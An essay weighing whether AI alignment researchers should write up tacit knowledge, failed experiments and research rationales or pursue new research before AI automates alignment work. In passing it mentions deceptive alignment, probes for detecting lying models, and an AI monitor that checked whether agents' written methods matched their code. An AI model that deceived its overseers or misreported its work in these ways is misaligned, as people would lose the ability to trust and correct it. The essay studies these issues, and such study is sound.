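# Writing up past alignment work or doing new research before AI automates it

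## The choice alignment researchers face

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many in 2025. Many of them expect AI to take over much of their work, and a good number want it to. Joe Carlsmith (2025) gives the usual reasoning in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*. Working out how to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) safely may take a huge amount of difficult research. AI can speed up the development of more capable models, and if safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time.

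OpenAI made automating alignment research a goal in 2023, when its Superalignment team set out to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team later dissolved, but one of its two leaders, Jan Leike, now runs alignment science at Anthropic and still has the same goal. Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well, rather than align superintelligence themselves.

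If this expectation is right, human work on alignment will still matter a lot for some time, perhaps years and perhaps less. Researchers now in the field have to choose how much of that time to spend writing up what they already know and how much to spend on new research.

### How automation arrives

Automation, meaning AI doing research with little human labour, happens gradually and reaches some kinds of work before others. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, distinguishes "pipeline automation" from "research automation".

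In pipeline automation, people design the procedure and AI carries it out, adapting it slightly to each case. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, has many examples. Researchers find "features", internal patterns that respond to some type of input, and someone then has to label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it. Once people have settled the conceptual question of what to look for, the labelling is repetitive and a language model can do it. Hobbhahn expects such pipelines to start from simple protocols and grow more sophisticated as developers add expert knowledge, by putting it in the prompt, letting the model look it up, or training on it. He expects AI agents to later build large parts of new techniques, and eventually to do the narrow conceptual work the pipeline needs as well, while people steer and check.

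Research automation means handing over the research process itself, ideas included. The purpose is to create and test new insights, which no established protocol supplies. Hobbhahn expects it to go through five stages:

| Stage | What AI can do | Its new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic help, such as extending a list of examples or answering simple questions | No good ones |
| 2 | Well-scoped projects of 30 minutes, with some design decisions of its own | Mostly useless |
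| 3 | Well-scoped projects of 4 hours | Hit-and-miss |
| 4 | Projects of 8 hours or more, even loosely specified ones | Pretty useful |
| 5 | Projects of several months, even loosely specified ones, with almost all decisions its own | As good as a top researcher's |

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, based on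 evidence that Anthropic largely kept out of the published report. Models did worse at inventing methods from scratch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two frontier models to devise a new training method, and the better one reached 15% of the improvement that a human-written paper had achieved.

Each of Hobbhahn's stages pairs a task length with a quality of ideas, but in machine learning the quality of AI systems' ideas seems to have fallen behind the length of the tasks they can do. The best systems can do tasks long enough for stage four, but on the one invention task that Owen and Bye set, they looked more like stage three, or worse.

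Alignment work shows the same unevenness. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) sorts it into four categories, ordered by how soon he expects AI to take them over. The first is execution to a specification, such as running a known set of tests on a new model. The second is open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The third is formalization, which means turning a vague worry into a precise question. For example, researchers worry about "deceptive alignment", roughly a model that behaves well in training for the wrong reasons, but someone has to define it precisely enough for a test to measure the right thing. The last is judgement about which research directions are worth pursuing. Africa attributes this order to factors such as how easily the output can be checked, how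 well specified the task is, and how many examples exist to train on. Writing in March 2026, he expected near-full automation of the first category within 6 to 12 months and no step change in formalization within 18 months.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion using a coarser distinction, between empirical and conceptual alignment research. He thinks empirical research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is checked mainly by people thinking about it, a check he calls underpowered. He would automate empirical research first and use it to help with conceptual research.

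A single researcher's week usually contains hours from several of these categories, so she will not wake up one morning to find her whole job gone. The handoff, the point at which AI takes over a line of research that people began, will come at different dates for different parts of what she does. (Carlsmith keeps the word for something more drastic, the stage at which humans no longer play any meaningful role in the safety or quality of automated alignment research.)

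Hobbhahn's distinction also affects how useful a written record could be. A pipeline depends on human know-how, which someone has to record before a developer can add it. The need is much less obvious at the most advanced stage of research automation, since an AI system whose ideas match a top researcher's can presumably work out a good deal for itself. Hobbhahn expects such systems to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete. He says they will "bitter-lesson" it, an allusion to Rich Sutton's essay on how general methods with more computing power keep overtaking hand-built human knowledge. He wants the preparation to provide a head start of a few months or years, so that people can use each AI system straight away to make the next one safer.

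### Two uses of the same hours

Documentation means recording past work so that others, human or AI, can use it. New results are findings, methods, proofs or tools that did not exist before.

Ruth, an imaginary researcher, has spent 7,500 hours working on alignment over five years. Some of that time went into papers that anyone can read. The rest produced half-finished drafts, code that only she can run, failed experiments, and opinions about the field that she has explained to two or three colleagues.

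OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says that such a system could also do alignment research. If that happened on schedule and immediately ended the usefulness of Ruth's own research, she would have a little under 2,000 working hours left, counting from December 2026. Both are big assumptions. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, writes that a naive extrapolation of the current speed-up would bring superintelligence within a year. That would leave Ruth fewer than 1,500 working hours.

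Ruth could write down three kinds of things. The first is *tacit knowledge*, the know-how and judgement that a researcher uses but has not put into words. Ruth reads a lot of transcripts of models under test, and she can usually tell a model that is lying from one that has lost track of the question. If a colleague asked her how, she would start by pointing to examples.

A *failed attempt* is a line of work that someone tried and gave up, whether the idea, the method or the execution was at fault. In her second year Ruth trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect lies. It scored well until she changed the subject matter of the test questions, because it had learned to recognise topics instead of lies. She dropped the project after four months and still isn't sure whether the idea was bad or only her dataset. The record should also include that uncertainty,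 because the idea may be worth retrying if only the dataset was bad.

The third kind is the *agenda rationale*, a researcher's reasons for choosing one direction and rejecting others. Ruth works on monitoring what models do. Years ago she decided against trying to prove mathematical guarantees about them, because she expects companies to deploy powerful models long before any such proof is ready. In her papers she reports what came of that decision but doesn't argue for it.

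Some of this material already exists in raw form as process records, such as the logs, version histories and transcripts that researchers produce as they work. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, an early proposal, suggests collecting far more of them, including screen recordings, keystrokes, recordings of meetings and a running spoken commentary, to train future models to imitate how alignment researchers work. Such data might matter because, as Carlsmith notes, alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback.

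Writing up past work and doing new research overlap somewhat. Hobbhahn suggests that where he expects automation to have a very strong effect, researchers might sensibly spend a meaningful part of their time writing well-scoped project proposals for AI to carry out, instead of doing the projects themselves. He thinks this suits work that can run in parallel better than work in which each step depends on the last. Writing a proposal counts as documentation if Ruth has had the idea for two years and is only now writing it down. If she has to come up with the idea first, most of the effort is new research.

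### The next hour

Researchers can divide their time between writing up past work and doing new research, so Ruth repeatedly decides how to spend the next hour. The opportunity cost of spending it on a write-up is the value of the best thing she could have done instead.

An hour of documentation tends to be worth less the more a researcher has already done. In her first ten hours, she might list everything she tried and abandoned, with a paragraph on each. By the three-hundredth, she would be annotating the scripts that draw her graphs. The value of research hours also varies, but less regularly, since a project can yield nothing for months and then produce results within a week.

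Knowing which kind of work is worth more in total doesn't settle which to do next. Suppose Ruth believes that her research as a whole is worth ten times as much as any notes she could leave. If she has written nothing down so far, her next hour might still be better spent on notes, because it could produce the most useful page of notes she will ever write, while an hour of research would add to a project that has already had a thousand. Conversely, a colleague who has kept careful notes for years can think that the field as a whole neglects documentation and still have no reason to do more of it herself. Ruth could also think that documentation deserves a tenth of her year, which is 150 hours or a little over a month of work, without thinking that she should make a career of it.

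The two uses also overlap, because new research includes some hours of writing. Suppose Ruth builds a lie-detecting probe that still works when the topic changes, but the only evidence is a notebook that nobody else can follow. The result is effectively lost, because neither her colleagues nor an AI system can build on it.

Writing up is also a way of doing research, because it exposes errors. When Ruth types that she controlled for topic, she stops to check whether she did. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built a similar check into an experiment with AI agents, whose best methods outscored the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method before it trained anything, and a separate AI monitor rejected the method if the paper differed materially from the code.

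Errors of this kind can do more harm in alignment than in most fields. In other fields, later research or a system's real-world behaviour tends to reveal missed mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that alignment lacks such safe feedback loops, and an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone catches the error.

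Few people would dispute that researchers should spend the hours it takes to write up a current result so that others can use and check it. They disagree about writing that no current project requires, such as an account of the probe from Ruth's second year, how she recognizes when a model is lying, or why she passed over mathematical guarantees. She could leave all of this unwritten and still publish just as many papers.

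## Whether documentation is undervalued

Most of the people who would benefit from Ruth's unwritten notes are not Ruth. The usual argument that researchers document too little starts there, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Most of the benefit of a write-up goes to people other than its author.
2. Researchers get jobs, grants and status for new positive results, and hardly anything for notes on old or failed work.
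3. So they document less than the field as a whole would want.
4. AI systems can read everything that anyone writes down, so documentation is worth more than it used to be.

Write-ups and research both mostly benefit other people. If Ruth builds a lie detector that works, she gets a paper and perhaps a better job, and everyone else can use the detector. Her choice between the two depends on how much of the benefit she gets back from each. Suppose her career gives her back a tenth of the value of her research and a hundredth of the value of her write-ups. If she cares only about her career, she will keep choosing research until an hour spent on write-ups is worth ten times as much to the field as an hour of research. The field would benefit if she switched as soon as write-ups were worth slightly more. If both shares were a tenth, she would divide her time correctly even if she cared only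 about her career.

So the argument depends on researchers getting much less credit for notes than for results. That is probably true in alignment too, but it may matter less, since many people joined the field because they worry about what AI will do. Someone who cares about the benefit to everyone will write notes even when they do nothing for her career. She might still document too little, but only if she underestimates how useful her notes are.

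### The exchange under Krueger's post

Alignment researchers argued about much of this in 2023. In *Publish or perish*, David Krueger (2023), an academic, recounted conversations in which he had urged people working on AI safety outside universities to write up their work properly and submit it to machine-learning venues. They said that this seemed like a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. He pointed out that people they didn't know might have valuable expertise. They agreed, but they didn't know how to write such papers, and when he suggested learning or hiring someone, nobody had the time or wanted to.

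Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem, and that their funding should depend on producing "legible outputs", meaning work that outsiders can follow and judge. He later had the more cynical thought that not publishing creates a moat around your research, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to you, and nobody more skilled will make your work obsolete.

One commenter found the moat explanation far-fetched. The commenter thought people were sincere when they said that formatting their work for academia wasn't worth the effort, but that they might be exaggerating the effort because the job is boring and frustrating. This also seems a more likely explanation for Ruth's silence about her failed probe than a wish to guard it from competitors.

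Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works partly on neuroscience, disliked the blanket rule. Getting papers into machine-learning conferences takes a lot of time, and someone who says it isn't worth their time might be right or wrong. Krueger seemed to think almost everyone was erring in the same direction, which Byrnes didn't find obvious.

David Manheim, who writes for both journals and forums, replied that almost everyone was undervaluing documentation. He called publication a public good, roughly meaning that everyone can use it whether or not they helped pay for it. The effort of publishing will therefore outweigh the benefit to the author far more often than it outweighs the benefit to everybody. Manheim argued that if the goal is aligned AI, people should count the benefit to the field.

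Byrnes replied with a different argument about incentives. Grants, jobs and status come from legible signs of progress, so everyone has a reason to invest too little in actual progress. Academics, for example, constantly complain that their colleagues oversell results, chase fashionable topics and split one finding into several papers.

He then separated three activities: figuring things out, telling the community that already works on catastrophic risks from AI, and telling the wider machine-learning field. He wanted some effort to go into telling the wider field, but computer-science academics who worry about AI already do that constantly, and he leaned towards thinking the community did too much of it at the margin. For some people and projects, he thought, getting results into a conference would halve both how much they figured out and how much they told their own community. The loss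 could be much larger if it also changed what they chose to work on.

Manheim agreed that people put too much effort into signs of progress. But he thought you can very easily believe you are making actual progress when a reviewer would quickly show that someone else has already done the work, or that you haven't thought it through. He also thought that people wrote poor forum posts, and that if they wrote clearly for their own community, reaching outsiders would take them far less work. Neither Manheim nor Byrnes had data. Byrnes's factor of two was a guess about some projects, and Manheim's claim that publishing is usually worth it was a judgement from experience.

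Byrnes objected to polished papers, and very little of his objection applies to rough notes. The hours he wanted to save go into formatting, satisfying reviewers and choosing topics they like, none of which a page about a failed probe needs. He writes a lot of blog posts himself and said they take "absurdly less time". He wanted to protect communication within a researcher's own community, and Ruth's page would count as that. His point about incentives also supports writing such notes, because a page about a failure is a poor sign of progress and won't get anyone a job, so researchers have little career reason to write one.

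If funders took Krueger's advice and counted notes as legible outputs, they would probably get a lot of notes that look thorough. Manheim's worry about quality applies more strongly to notes than to papers, because nobody reviews notes and a muddled one can take readers more time than it saves.

The commenter who doubted the moat still agreed with Krueger that more people should publish. The plan, the commenter wrote, had been to do the research first and communicate it when the time was right, and "well now we are out of time so the time is right". Looking back after two years, another commenter saw significant movement towards clearer writing and academic publication. If that is right, the field has already corrected part of the shortfall Krueger complained about, at least for work that succeeded.

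### A registry for failed experiments

Aaron Scher, another alignment researcher, considered a more ambitious idea for work that fails, a registry where researchers would submit their protocols before running an experiment. Ideally it would be tied to a journal that guaranteed to publish the results, including negative and neutral ones. Researchers could then see what others had tried and avoid repeating it.

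He also thought automated researchers might benefit. Deploying AI systems safely may require complicated forecasts of their behavior, based on many thousands of studies. No human could read and combine that many, but an AI system might be able to, and negative results from even very small experiments could help it.

After making this case, Scher decided that the registry didn't seem like a very good idea. Writing up a negative result might take too much effort, especially for a venue that the relevant researchers don't respect. Submissions would need competent reviewers, and the best people for the job might have better uses for their time. The registry would also need many researchers to take part, and even then the benefit to the field might not be worth it. Scher also worried about poor and hazardous entries. He thought a few easier measures could get some of the benefit. Higher-status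 researchers could publicly call for negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

This judgment applies to an institution, where much of the effort goes into reviewing and getting everyone to join. Posting a page on one's own requires neither and takes much less effort. *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025) is an example. A researcher on sabbatical tried several independent projects, dropped some of them quickly, and wrote up the dropped ones that still had something worth reporting, without involving a journal or registry.

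### How much goes unwritten

Social scientists have measured how many failed studies go unreported. These studies are usually impossible to count because no one else knows about them. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, got round this by using TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers who win a competition for places. TESS keeps a list of every experiment, and reviewers approve each design in advance, so the failures aren't simply badly designed studies.

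Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Researchers had published about 60% of those with strong results but only 20% of those with null results (most or all hypotheses unsupported). They never wrote up 65% of the experiments with null results. Among the experiments they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

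The authors were therefore the main obstacle, and 26 of them explained by email what had happened. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, surveyed people who applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018. Among those whose experiments TESS ran, the share of null results that nobody wrote up had since fallen to 28%. That is a big drop, though it rests on only 46 null studies, and Moniz and colleagues think the 2014 paper probably helped. Journals published 81% of the submitted null results and 82% of the significant ones. Many authors seem to have given up because they expected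 a bias against null results that editors didn't have, although the null results people submit may be better than the rest.

Researchers expect a bias against null results. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of studies and randomly varied whether the main effect was large or close to zero, while keeping the precision the same. A null result lowered the economists' estimate of the chance of publication by 14 percentage points. The economists also rated studies with null results as lower in quality and importance, and journal editors marked them down about as much as PhD students did.

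In some places the expectation may be correct. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) found strong selection for significant results across political science. This selection was weaker for studies with registered plans and for randomised experiments, which include the TESS studies, so editors elsewhere may well be less willing to publish null results than those in the TESS data.

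None of this transfers neatly to alignment. A null result from TESS answers a precise question with an adequate sample, while Ruth doesn't know whether her idea or her dataset was at fault, so a typical unreported failure in alignment may be less useful. But she can post on a forum without an editor's approval. Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers, and *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* covers 1,489 of them who had null results and thought it important to share such results, but had never tried. Of these, 69% expected journals to reject their results and 52% didn't know where to submit. Only 20% thought it would take too much time. Forums remove the two most common obstacles, so if alignment researchers still don't write up their failures, they have probably lost interest or don't expect anyone to care.

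There seems to be no comparable count for AI safety. The subject came up in 2026, when Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a new journal for mainly theoretical alignment research in *An alignment journal coming soon*. A commenter asked whether it would accept papers on the strength of their experimental design, before anyone knew the results. One of the organisers personally thought this was low priority given the resources it would take, because foundational work is less prone to publication bias than psychology or economics, but invited anyone who thought alignment had a big problem with such bias to say more. The commenter accepted the point about foundational work and offered no figures. The organiser's point does not cover empirical alignment research, where most of the failed probes are.

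Even a high count of missing results would need careful interpretation. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered before running randomised trials. Eight or nine years later, 58% of the hypotheses had no publicly available result. But about two-thirds of the available results were null, so reluctance to report nulls can't fully explain the gap. In about half the cases where researchers explained why a result was missing, the intervention had failed or never happened, or nobody had collected the data. Those cases had no finding to report, although in alignment the reason for such a failure might itself be worth a paragraph.

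Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues also tried to get the missing results out of the authors, which makes their work a partial test of Scher's small grants. They randomly assigned studies to different kinds of encouragement:

| What the authors received | Effect on available results |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Comparison group |
| An email and a blank report form | None |
| An email and a form already filled in with each hypothesis and the closest result the team could find | Up about 7 percentage points |
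| The filled-in form, plus an offer of $1,500 or 30 hours of an assistant's time | Up about 6 points, no better than the form alone |

Researchers on six studies accepted the assistant's help, and none took the money. The form seems to have worked because someone else had read the research and done the tedious part. Even so, more than half of the "new" results were already public but hard to find, and only a quarter had been unavailable before. Salaried economists may also care less about $1,500 than an independent alignment researcher living from grant to grant. Still, if a funder could pay for only one option, the trial favours paying someone to draft the notes for Ruth to correct over paying Ruth to write them.

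### Whether anyone would read it

Documentation helps only if somebody reads it, and researchers often don't read what already exists. Byrnes said that when he contacts the author of a peer-reviewed paper he has read closely, he sometimes hears that he may be the first person to read it that closely, apart from collaborators and referees. Another alignment researcher campaigned in 2022 for forum posts to include sections on related work, hoping that writing them would make people read more of it. By 2026 this researcher was much less enthusiastic, because authors learned some names but rarely searched the literature properly, and many of their sections misrepresented the papers they cited. There are a great many papers, and most researchers are right to spend most of their time on their own work.

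If people barely read finished papers, they are unlikely to read Ruth's notes on a probe that didn't work. The field might already be producing about as much documentation as human readers can use.

An AI agent can read every note in the field before it starts a project. So the complaint about human readers is a fairly good reason to expect AI readers to matter, if they make good use of what they read. Experiments would have to test that. If they do, Ruth's notes become more valuable to the field without helping her career, and the gap widens between what she wants to write and what others would like her to write.

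But an AI system that can read everything may also be able to redo the work with few resources. Ruth's probe took four months, or about 500 hours. Suppose she would need three hours to write a note about it, and the note has a 1% chance of saving another researcher from the same dead end. The expected saving is five hours, so she should write it. But suppose the next person to have the idea hands it to an AI agent, which reaches the same dead end using resources worth five hours of a researcher's time. The expected saving falls to three minutes. The note would then be worth writing only if more than sixty agents each had a 1% chance of repeating the work, assuming they leave no notes for one another. Sixty agents is not many by current standards. Whether AI raises or lowers the value of a record therefore depends on the resources needed to repeat the work and on how many agents would otherwise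 repeat it.

### What would show undervaluation

A reasonable start would be to take every alignment project that a grant-maker funded in a given year and find out what became of each, as Franco and colleagues did with TESS. Researchers could also ask people who abandoned a project whether they later learned that someone else had already failed at it. If that happens often, the field is repeating the same mistakes, but if it almost never happens, leaving many failures unwritten may be harmless.

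To find out whether researchers should document more than they do now, someone has to get them to do it and see what happens. A funder could randomly pick a hundred alignment researchers from a larger group of volunteers, send each of them a draft summary of their abandoned projects, and ask them to spend ten hours correcting and extending it. The other volunteers would carry on as usual. The funder would then give the finished summaries to a random subset of the people and AI agents starting related projects, and measure how much time the summaries saved and whether the projects turned out better.

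The notes would take 1,000 hours to write, about what one researcher works in eight months. If readers got less out of them than the field gets from eight more months of an ordinary alignment researcher's work, people who don't write up their failures are making the right choice.

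## What can be written down and what it costs

Ruth could write for all ten hours of that imagined trial and still leave out a lot of what she knows. She could describe her failed probe with a few facts about what she tried and what happened. Her reasons for working on monitoring would fill a page or two, and she has already explained them to a few colleagues. Her skill at telling a lying model from a confused one is harder to write down. Sociologists who studied similar skills in other sciences found that written accounts often fail to pass them on.

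### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins traced how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The laser was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simpler version could make another in a few days. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or taken on someone who had worked there.

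Some authors left things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing else. Authors who were more willing to share could have solved this part of the problem by writing more.

But the builders didn't fully understand their own lasers. One builder had four contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory's laser worked because of a property of its transformer that people at the time thought insignificant. Some of the advice was misleading. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and implied that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A second laboratory found this machining impossible, but a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape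 and a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of those lasers worked perfectly.

Personal contact avoided these problems, but it took a lot of the experts' time. One of the inventors told Collins that his development programme had stopped for a full year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. Ruth could teach two or three colleagues by sitting next to them, but she couldn't do that for every AI agent that starts a project on lie detection.

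### The unsaid and the hard to say

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s. It includes things nobody has bothered to write down and things perhaps nobody could, and more time spent writing helps only with the first. Collins later divided it into five kinds in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). The examples from Ruth's work show how one might record each kind.

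| Kind | What it means | Ruth's example | What might record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The expert keeps it back, or the journal has no room | She threw out 200 ambiguous test questions | A sentence in a write-up |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise that others need to hear it | She reads the model's activity at the last word of each answer | An interviewer who asks the right question |
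| Ostensive | Showing works where describing doesn't | What an evasive answer looks like | Labelled examples |
| Unrecognised | The expert doesn't know that it matters | An old software library whose default settings happen to suit her data | Logs and version histories |
| Uncognizable | People do it without knowing how | Sensing that a transcript is off before she can say why | Perhaps nothing |

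Collins applied this list to a case in which some important details were already in print. Physicists in Moscow had reported for about twenty years that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, but nobody in the West could match their measurements until 1999. The Russians hung each crystal from a thread, and their book mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. A group in Glasgow used a different grease until one of the Russians came to work with them. Even then, nobody could describe the right amount of grease in words. The visitor also taught the group patience. They used to accept a result after a morning of runs that agreed, but he would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

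Collins suggested an easy improvement to written reports. Authors should say how many months and attempts a result took, and how many it still takes them. A reader who knows that the first success took 165 runs won't give up after ten.

### What weapons designers feared losing

American nuclear weapons laboratories have tried much harder than the laser builders to make their knowledge explicit. They have put it into programs of up to a million lines, which simulate explosions on some of the world's fastest computers. For a 1995 study that appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired laboratory staff. The designers among them said that the programs still depended on human judgement, since every program contained approximations and experienced people had a feel for which parts to trust. One designer had tried to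 put everything into a classified textbook but couldn't because it was "too dynamic." New designers learned by working with senior ones, and needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully.

Designers checked that judgement against test explosions, and considered a prediction "pretty good" if the real explosion came within 25% of it. Many dreaded a permanent ban on testing, which would leave their successors relying much more on the programs as the people who knew the programs' weaknesses retired. In 2005 the head of the agency responsible for the weapons told Slate (*When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*) that few people at the laboratories had ever taken a weapon from concept to service. They "could all be carried in one bus", he said, and most could retire the next day.

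MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, a country that wanted them again would have to partly reinvent them. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarises one piece of their historical evidence. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it.

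This isn't strong evidence about tacit knowledge, since much of the Soviet effort went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. The designers also had an interest in seeming irreplaceable. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people who took short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. A written description probably preserves enough to build a rough version but loses the judgement needed to build a reliable one.

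### Where alignment research differs

Most alignment research consists of text and code, which makes it much easier to copy than physical equipment. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up without knowing why. But if Ruth shares her code, her data and the model she used, anyone can run the same probe. Papers alone aren't enough. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that machine-learning papers fully specify less than half of what someone needs to reproduce them. Many of the missing details are in the code, though.

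Ruth can also paste an evasive answer into her write-up and underline the evasive part, whereas a physicist can't enclose the right amount of grease with an article. If she spent five minutes labelling each of 100 transcripts and explaining the label in a sentence, she would have a decent record of her skill in a little over eight hours. A colleague or an AI system could study half of the transcripts, label the other half, and check how often their labels matched hers.

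Her judgement about what to work on is harder to record. LessWrong's *Research Taste* defines taste as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry, and lists about thirty posts, many of which try to put some of it into words. Such advice is often sound but doesn't settle a particular case. For example, one researcher's list of maxims includes both that most plausible-sounding techniques don't work and that a good idea can take many tries. When Ruth was deciding whether to drop her probe, she would have agreed with both, but she needed to know which one applied. Researchers aren't even aware of some of their own thinking. In a 2022 survey, an alignment researcher reported spending about a fifth of the time staring into space and letting ideas come, with "no conscious access to what is happening".

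Alignment researchers also find it harder to tell whether they have learned a skill correctly. A laboratory that had misunderstood its instructions soon found out, because its laser didn't work. Someone who learns from Ruth's labels to recognise lying models will also learn her mistakes, and may not notice for years. People seldom know for certain which transcripts contain lies, except in experiments where researchers told the model to lie. Much conceptual research has no such experiments, so the people who do it are in roughly the position the weapons designers feared.

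### Three ways to make a record

The obvious way to record a project is to write it up afterwards. BorisTheBrave, the researcher on sabbatical, did this for three projects in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, giving each a few paragraphs and links to a brief write-up and the code. In one project he trained small models to memorise random true-or-false facts and looked for the mechanism. He concluded that what the models learned depended on coincidences in the facts, so there was probably no meaningful mechanism to find. In another he tried a new tool for finding features and improved one measure of its performance by 10%. He stopped because he wasn't convinced the features were good enough and he had several other things to do. Even this short account is useful, because a reader can see that the memorisation idea is probably bad but that the tool might still work.

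Retrospective accounts tend to leave out the embarrassing parts. A commenter on the post wanted to hear about projects that had ended earlier and about obvious blunders, since newcomers tend to repeat them, but didn't really find any. The commenter also found that one project's code was in a private repository. Readers objected to calling inconclusive results failures, so BorisTheBrave titled the sequel *My Minor AI Safety Research Projects (Q3 2025)* (2025).

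People also misremember. The Russian visitor left the Glasgow group a piece of sapphire that he believed could reach the high value. The group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it. When they told him they were having trouble, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this piece had never been as good as he had said.

A process record, kept during the work, avoids much of this. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher, kept a public log in November 2023, *Thomas Kwa’s research journal*, because he thought scientists were probably repeating one another's mistakes. His entries include the kind of blunder that the commenter found missing from BorisTheBrave's post. After about 14 days of work, Kwa looked at how a network was playing on a Go board and found that it only moved in one of two corners. "I wish I had checked this earlier", he wrote, and added that the project could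 go on if he changed the rules for the next training run. Six months later, he might have remembered only that the first run hadn't worked. However, a reader has to get through days of plans and software trouble to find that paragraph.

The 2023 proposal to record researchers' screens, meetings and spoken commentary as training data for AI went much further. Nobody would have to watch all the recordings. Researchers could start with the version histories of their documents, which already exist. The author preferred to collect too much, since people can trim recordings later but can't recover what they never recorded.

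Most of this takes little time, except for the spoken commentary. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who had filmed himself working on a small problem, estimated that narrating his thoughts would make the work take 10–20% longer. At that rate, narrating everything would add 150 to 300 hours a year to Ruth's work, while narrating one hour a week would add only five to ten hours a year.

Privacy is a bigger problem. Stored screen recordings and private conversations would let a hacker or an insider do a lot of damage, and some of the research might itself be dangerous to release. Everyone in a recorded meeting has to agree to the recording. The author also worried that a reputation for constant surveillance would put off new recruits to the field, and suggested keeping participation voluntary and perhaps letting researchers store their own data.

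Coding agents have since made part of that plan much easier. When Ruth works through an agent, the session already contains her instructions, the code, the results and many of her changes of mind as text. Liu and colleagues built a tool, the Live Research Manager, that uses this record. It doesn't interrupt her while she works. At the end of a session, it has the agent pick out events from the conversation, such as decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. For a dead end, it stores the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. It also labels where each event came from, so an idea the AI suggested stays marked as a suggestion until the researcher confirms it.

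Liu and colleagues say that this allows the whole process to be captured at "negligible marginal cost". That seems about right for the writing, but somebody still has to check the entries. The tool can also only use what reaches the session, which excludes a conversation over lunch or a doubt that Ruth never typed. And when a researcher drops a topic, the tool treats that as one sign that they consider a finding settled. Kwa shelved his Go project the day he found the problem, but he said that the problem didn't kill it. If he hadn't said so, an automatic record could easily have listed the project as a dead end.

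AI can also help document finished work by drafting the record or interviewing the researcher. Liu and colleagues' second tool, the ARA Compiler, turns old papers, code and experiment logs into a structured record. It compares the code with the paper to find settings and tricks missing from the paper, and it takes dead ends from the logs. However, it can't recover the reason for a decision if nobody logged it.

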